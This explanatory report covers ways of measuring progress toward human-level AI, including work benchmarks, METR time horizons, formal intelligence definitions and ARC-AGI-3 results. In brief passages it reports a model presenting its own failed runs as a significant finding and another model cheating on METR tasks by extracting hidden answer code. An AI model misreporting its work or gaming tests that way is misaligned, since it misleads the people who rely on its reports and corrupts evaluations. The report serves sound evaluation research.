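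The judges used Epoch AI's standards for its employees, written as a list of requirements. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models it tested, including the two that lead Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores, met the employee standard.

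Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. This keeps the test useful for comparing new models, but it also makes progress look slower. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, AI will always appear unable to do the job, so readers need to know how many tasks were dropped.

### Why the tests disagree

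GPT-6 Astra's results on four tests of professional work show how little a single percentage means.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | about 21% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | 65% |

The highest score in the table, Epoch AI's 65%, is the share of requirements the model met on a test it failed. The Remote Labor Index's 21% is the share of whole projects judged as good as a professional's. A model could meet most of the requirements on every project without completing any project.

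Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the rest. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models can produce with little specialised software. The Remote Labor Index includes animation and 3D design, which require an agent to operate graphical programs and judge the result by eye. The length of the work is a less likely cause. METR's time horizons rest on the idea that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in its freelance projects. Models could produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music that a skilled person transcribes quickly.

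Researchers also disagree about which tasks a test should include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a government list of occupations. Their test has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They leave out real estate and government because much of the work there cannot justify the price of a leading model. This makes sense for comparing expensive models, but it would be a poor way to find out whether AI can do most economically valuable work, which includes both fields.

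No test comes close to covering every occupation, so researchers who want that breadth usually estimate how "exposed" each job is to AI. GovAI's *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* describes how experts or a set of rules classify tasks as exposed or not, using written descriptions from a database such as the US government's O*NET. This method covers a large part of the economy with little effort, but it doesn't involve observing an AI do the work. An exposure estimate is therefore a forecast about performance and cannot confirm that a milestone has been reached.

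Tests also differ in how much context they supply. The writer of a GDPval task has already decided what the problem is, which files matter and what the finished product should be. Making these decisions is a large part of many jobs. Epoch AI's test leaves more of them to the model, and Hong and colleagues found that models did worst on open-ended tasks, including those where they had to pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a cluttered chart even when given many samples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

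Scores also depend on judges' preferences. A freelance client, an experienced professional and an employer may want different things from the same piece of work, and polish can hide errors from any of them. Comparing a system's work with a single professional's also makes scores harder to interpret. If two equally good professionals did the same project and judges had to pick a winner, each would win about half the time. Counting ties as successes would raise that rate somewhat. Matching people on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index may therefore mean scoring a little above 50%, or well above it if judges call many ties, rather than 100%. Fable 5.2's 41.3% could be closer to an ordinary freelancer's level than it looks. Giving the same briefs to a second group of freelancers would show what score people get when judged the same way.

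Epoch AI's standard may be strict for a similar reason. Hong and colleagues write that a manager would reject or send back every one of the models' submissions if it came from an employee. But managers often send back a new employee's first draft, and the models had no chance to revise theirs.

Some of the failures were worse than a rough draft, and an average score doesn't show this. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A report like this could meet most of the requirements on a checklist and still mislead anyone who relied on it. The Remote Labor Index accounts for serious faults better within a project, since one can make the whole project a failure. But its overall rate counts a near miss and an unusable file equally as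 failures, and it doesn't show whether a model can do some projects of every kind or all projects of a few kinds.

Forecasters are safer following one test over time than comparing scores across tests. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, which is strong evidence that the amount of freelance work AI can do is growing quickly. Epoch AI's results are equally strong evidence that, in November 2026, leading models could not take over its staff's jobs without supervision.

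### Why employment figures cannot settle the question

The two milestones in the expert surveys concern whether AI could feasibly do people's jobs. Employers decide whether to adopt it, so counting how many people have jobs is no substitute for testing what AI can do.

The surveys define their milestones by what could be built. In its questions about individual tasks, the 2023 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Full automation of labour likewise requires only that machines "could be built" to do every occupation. Read literally, this definition could be met before anyone had built the machines or employment had changed.

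Employment could also stay high for years after capable machines went on sale, because firms would have to reorganise their work, regulators might require a human professional, and some customers would prefer people. High employment is therefore weak evidence that the milestone has not been reached.

Employment can also fall without AI having reached this milestone. Suppose a firm employs ten designers and AI does half of each designer's work. If the firm sells the same number of designs as before, it needs only five designers. If lower prices double its sales, it still needs all ten. In both cases, the AI can do only half of a designer's job. A recession could also eliminate five of the jobs even if the firm used no AI.

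Epoch AI is a small example of the difference. It now partly automates the chart-making that Fable 5.1 learned to do well, but in October 2026 it was still growing and had vacancies for designers and other staff, as Mantell and Stewart report.

The argument would no longer hold if machines took over nearly all paid work and output held up, because it would then be unreasonable to doubt that they could do the work. Large-scale replacement in one occupation would also be good evidence about that occupation, although employers sometimes accept worse work because it is cheaper, which the HLMI definition does not allow. Employment data can therefore confirm the milestone, but only after most of the consequences have arrived, and they cannot rule it out before then.

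They also don't show why AI's economic effects have been smaller than its benchmark scores might suggest. One explanation is that firms are slow to use capable systems that already exist. Hong and colleagues suggest another, that work meeting 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. Either would produce the same employment figures for now, but under the first, change would be gradual as firms adapt, while under the second, employers would hand over each task soon after models cross the threshold for it.

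## Measuring ability by how long tasks take people

The evaluation group METR measures AI ability by how long tasks take a skilled person, rather than by a percentage score. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. Forecasters can choose a length, such as a month of work, and estimate when models will reach it.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

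METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR chooses self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. Skilled contractors, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt the tasks while METR times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
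3. Each AI model attempts every task six times, as an agent with tools.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub>(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>.

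Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6. At 80% the left side is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6, so reaching 1.39 takes 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 halvings. The 80% horizon is therefore 16/2<sup>2.31</sup>, or about 3.2 hours. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is under five minutes.

Real gaps are similar in size. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5.

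The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long a model can run unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running for a long time doesn't lengthen the horizon. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

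The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a model's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Giving a model a second try may therefore help less than a 50% success rate suggests.

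### Results from 2025 to November 2026

METR published its first results in March 2025. For leading models released since 2019, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, but for models released since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

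| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. She did not take that estimate literally, because the model could already do most of the tasks and the few it failed were weak evidence of where its limit was.

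In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

A different problem, cheating, affected the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected cheating attempts and whether it counted them as failures.

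In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours, the length of a working week, by the end of the year.

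### Turning a horizon into a milestone

The AI Futures Project, whose model of AI research extrapolates from these measurements, has called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. To get a date from it, a forecaster has to choose a length, a reliability and a domain. If the horizon doubles every D months, the wait is:

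months = D × log<sub>2</sub>(required horizon / current horizon)

The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and uses the same slope of 0.6 as the earlier example. It compares METR's latest doubling time with the seven months METR first reported.

| Milestone | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours), 50%, software | July 2027 | February 2028 |
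| One working month, 80%, software | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours), 50%, software | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| One working year, 80%, software | April 2029 | July 2031 |
| One working year, 80%, field with horizons 100 times shorter | April 2031 | May 2035 |

At the faster rate, requiring tasks that take people a year instead of a month delays the projected date by about 13 months. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about eight months, and requiring 99% would add 28. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

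The choice of domain can matter more than either. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. A field whose horizons are 100 times shorter than software's is two years behind software if its horizons grow as quickly.

None of these lengths is obviously the human level. People work on projects for years, but some of METR's skilled contractors failed tasks that should have taken them hours. Forecasters usually choose a length by asking what an AI with that horizon could do. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, projected horizons of about six months by early 2028 if the recent pace continued. The essay's guess was that this would let AI companies do research about twice as fast, and that broadly human-level AI would follow in 2028 or 2029. The forecast depends heavily on the guess about research speed, which the horizon data cannot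 test.

The essay predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR's figures showed no slowdown as of November 2026. On the latest trend, models would reach a six-month horizon, counted as 1,000 working hours, in about April 2028.

Readers of the essay disagreed about which reliability to use. One suggested that users need a higher success rate when they cannot easily check the work or when failure has serious consequences. Software mistakes are usually easy to catch and undo, since programmers can run tests and restore a backup, but mistakes in a military operation are not. Readers also noticed that Opus 4.6 made a big jump at 50% reliability but lay close to the existing trend at 80%. A forecaster who followed the 80% line would have had less reason to move a predicted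 date earlier that month.

### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

These dates depend on each doubling of the horizon taking about as long as the last. This would be more plausible if each doubling of human time made a task harder for AI by the same amount, and METR assumes that it does when fitting its curve. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on results from 26 models and all 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates but never fall. They fitted the curve to part of the data and checked its predictions on tasks left out of the fit. It did better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

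The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. So METR's graph may be a good record of progress even where its units are misleading.

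The finding is a bigger problem for forecasts, which depend on tasks longer than any in the data. The longest of the 228 tasks takes about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. The rise might flatten again between a month and a year, perhaps because a year-long project consists largely of month-long pieces, and then the last doublings would come quickly. It might instead steepen if long projects need abilities that short ones do not.

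Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A small rise in score could be a large gain in ability, or the reverse. For a task such as making a scientific breakthrough, any success rate above zero would be transformative. Time horizons avoid part of this problem because an hour of human work means something outside the test. But Nguyen and Fithian's flat region shows that time horizons can rise steadily without ability rising steadily too.

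### How good the human timings are

METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks, which matter most for current models. When METR revised the test in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal reports that the human times in the November update are mostly estimates too.

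Timing people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the current rate of progress, the tasks would become too easy for models within months.

Errors in the human times seem to affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's times were consistently too long or too short by about as much as individuals differ, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date of a milestone by a little over four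 months.

METR averages the times of successful attempts only, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. Counting them increases the estimated task lengths and raises the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, those people's times would understate the length of the harder tasks, and the true trend would be steeper than measured.

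METR points to an error in the opposite direction, because its contractors are new to each task and probably take longer than an expert doing similar work in their own job. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer. An employer replacing somebody with years of experience on a project should expect a shorter AI horizon on that person's work.

### Checkable tasks and work that needs judgment

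METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. On projects with similarly clear goals, agents can sometimes go well beyond their measured horizons. Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that by early 2026 agents had written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months.

Clear goals also make training easier. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, and a computer can run a program or check a calculation thousands of times an hour. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

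METR accepts that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In its own experiments, agents did worse on messier tasks and scored much lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels.

In some fields, however, human time may be a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two are only weakly linked for video understanding, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of paid work. The Center for AI Safety found a similar result for the freelance projects in its Remote Labor Index. A forecaster can infer little from a horizon in such a field, because a model may fail tasks that take people five minutes and complete others that take them ten hours.

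The November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI that METR's researchers might use. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR saw some progress in designing tests, describing Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below" it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for judgment yet.

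Figures from inside AI companies also show a gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared these figures with horizons extrapolated from METR's results using Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Naam found that, at 80% reliability, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long, and about 9 minutes at Google, where it was 41 times as long. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

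An 80% threshold may exaggerate the difference. If one in five of the tasks that employees hand over is impossible or badly explained, no system can reach 80%. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. With a slope of 0.6, that rise equals about 1.75 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every four months, which is close to METR's trend.

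On this evidence, AI's horizon on real research work is much shorter than on METR's tasks, but it may be growing almost as fast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours on real work is about 14 months behind the 40 hours on METR's tasks. The 80% figures imply a longer lag, and if Naam is right that they are growing slowly, the lag is increasing. Employees may also give agents harder work as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

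## Learning new tasks as efficiently as people

A time horizon measures how hard a task a model can complete, but not how much preparation the model needed. Some researchers think the preparation matters more, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any known task by supplying enough knowledge or practice. They would measure how little of either a system needs to learn something new. These researchers treat learning as close to the whole of intelligence, while it is one of ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

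### Why skill alone can mislead

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the best-known case for this view. François Chollet, an AI researcher, describes two ways to give a program skill without intelligence. Engineers can write their own understanding of a task into the program, as Deep Blue's builders did for chess, or they can supply enormous amounts of training data. For example, a program could store a good move for each of millions of situations in a video game and, in any new situation, look up the most similar one. With enough stored moves it could play superbly, but it would be useless at any other game.

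Chollet's main example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

Skill at chess is good evidence of general ability in a person, because people get good at chess by planning, remembering and studying. It is much weaker evidence in a machine, which may have reached the same skill by a shortcut.

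### Universal intelligence

An earlier proposal tried to avoid the problem by testing an agent on everything at once. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
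- μ is an environment, such as a game, that sends the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.

The term 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Deep Blue does very well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all others, so its total is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats them.

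Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can compute K for every environment. To do so, it would have to know which shorter programs eventually finish running. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a version that researchers could use as a test, and acknowledged that building one was not straightforward.

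The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance across many environments but rejects this justification. The choice matters because, under these weights, an environment as complicated as an ordinary workplace would count for almost nothing compared with the simplest games.

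### Chollet's definition

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the range of tasks. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, but can't survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but do worse than a very simple program when asked for the longest route. Chollet therefore thinks a test of general intelligence should cover the tasks people can do and use people as the standard.

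He also counts what a system started with and how much it was taught, which universal intelligence does not. His definition, slightly simplified, is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected value of (generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience))]

Priors measure how much of a good solution the system contained before training. Experience measures how much new and relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that the system could not get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that handled its training examples.

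Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other needs 0.5, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1 and counts as half as intelligent on this task. A system with the whole solution built in would score zero, because it would have nothing left to work out.

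Chollet measures all three quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate this formula exactly either. He presents it as a useful guide for research, not the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) supports the definition but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

### The first two ARC-AGI tests

Chollet built a test to go with the definition. In each ARC-AGI-1 task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The tasks require only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. This is meant to keep priors roughly equal for people and machines, and the use of new tasks is intended to stop test-takers from benefiting from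 practice.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper by the organisation that now runs the series, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 55.5%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but had more complicated rules, so a task took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best contest entry that year scored 24% (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). In December 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%.

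Practice soon became useful for the first two versions of ARC-AGI. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own answers and train on the ones it got right. ARC Prize believes that leading models have had this kind of practice, whether or not their developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it supplied grids of plain numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. But in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers.

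### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, each with several levels. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The opening level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

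ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. It made the private ones harder and different in kind, so that practising on the public games would help less.

To find out how well people do, it tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game once, without having seen it before. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level.

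The score depends on how many actions a player uses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each level:

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>, up to a maximum of 1.15

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI that uses twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning does not lower the score.

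The game score is an average of the level scores in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If an AI matches the baseline on the first three of five levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0)/15, or 47%. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average over all games.

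This rule measures only part of what Chollet's definition requires. It counts the experience a system gathers inside a game, but not the knowledge or practice the system had beforehand. The test uses unfamiliar games to keep that preparation from helping too much.

### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize announced that people could solve 100% of the games and that leading AI systems scored under 1%. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, which is a different measure from the AI score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. OpenAI estimated from the same recordings that the average tester would score 48%.

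A forum user, momom2, accused ARC Prize of designing the rules to guarantee a high human score and to hide any superhuman one. The accusation has some merit. The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, so it describes successful players rather than typical ones, and the cap hides most of the advantage of an AI that needs very few moves. But using the 48% figure would hardly have changed the comparison in the spring, when the best model scored 0.5%.

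ARC Prize has also made the standard easier. It originally compared AI with the second-best player on each level, then switched to the median player because one lucky choice could decide the result. At the same time, it raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so an AI can now score 100% overall without matching the human baseline on every level. For example, it could take 19% more actions than the baseline on the last of five levels if it earned the maximum on the other four.

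### From under 1% to 99.9%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%. Later in the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what a key did but could not use that to work out how the game worked. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level with a wrong idea of what clicking did, kept that idea, and got stuck on the second level.

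ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored far higher in September. ARC Prize tested the model on the 55 private games it uses for commercial models, with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

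The table shows the results at several settings for how much the model reasons. The costs are ARC Prize's totals divided by 55.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost per game | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

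With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. It now reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

### Judging the model or the whole system

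The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is mostly due to memory. OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part of it too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

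TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is the fair comparison. The headline goes too far, though, because Astra's result needed both the harness and a much better model. GPT-5.6 Sol also had a harness that preserved its reasoning, and it reached only 38.3% on easier games.

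ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before launch, researchers built harnesses around a few of the public games and then tried them on others. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness relied on the researchers' insight into particular games. Chollet had warned about this kind of skill, which comes from a system's developers rather than from its own ability to learn.

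The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no advice about games. OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The human testers remembered their earlier thoughts from one move to the next, so on this point the adapter makes the comparison with people closer. ARC Prize notes that a harness that lets a model write and run its own programs does not make the comparison closer, because the testers had no such tools.

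It therefore seems right to judge the whole system, provided that its developers did not adapt it to the test. The standard harness is still useful for comparing different companies' models. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it, and now publishes both scores.

Neither score shows how much similar practice Astra had in training. The 99.9% is strong evidence that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind from very few moves, but not that it needed as little total experience as a person, who may have played some video games but has not read a large part of the internet.

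### What a game costs

ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. At the 42% completion rate on the public games, each finished game cost about $35. Astra's best run cost $342 per game, about ten times as much. The true gap may be smaller, since fewer people would finish the harder private games. Even so, Astra costs more than people do to learn these games at a human level. If the price falls five- to tenfold a year, as Thompson found on other benchmarks, the gap will close in a year to a year and a half.

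ARC Prize also gives the cost of the electricity a tester's brain uses, about 0.067 cents per game. The $342 price of using Astra is about 500,000 times as much, but it also pays for chips, buildings and profit, so the ratio doesn't measure energy efficiency. Comparing energy use would require knowing how much electricity Astra used.

Specialised systems are already far cheaper. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with a freely available model, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. Even at the rental price of a B200, a much more powerful chip, the run would cost about $72, less than the cost of six human attempts. But the developer designed the entry for this contest, and the $72 doesn't include the human work of preparing it.

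### Why a perfect score isn't AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that fails to learn simple games that ordinary people can learn does not meet this definition, but learning them shows this ability for only one kind of skill. ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated this in September, when others were calling Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas people also learn in situations where the rules change and nobody has defined success.

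*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that the whole approach may measure a talent for one class of abstract puzzle. Real work may also draw on different abilities. GPT-6 Astra completed only about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

A test that can only show that AGI is absent still has to do so accurately. In the spring, ARC Prize presented its human data as proof that AGI did not yet exist. That conclusion was probably correct, but the scores exaggerated the gap between people and models, because some of the failures came from a harness that erased the models' reasoning.

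### Does the target keep moving?

ARC Prize plans to raise its standard as machines meet it, a practice that critics of AI benchmarks often complain about. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" that will need new versions of the test. On launch day, TBPN Digest (2026) reported that work on a fourth version had begun and that a fifth was planned. When ARC Prize can find no more gaps to test, it said, the field can declare AGI.

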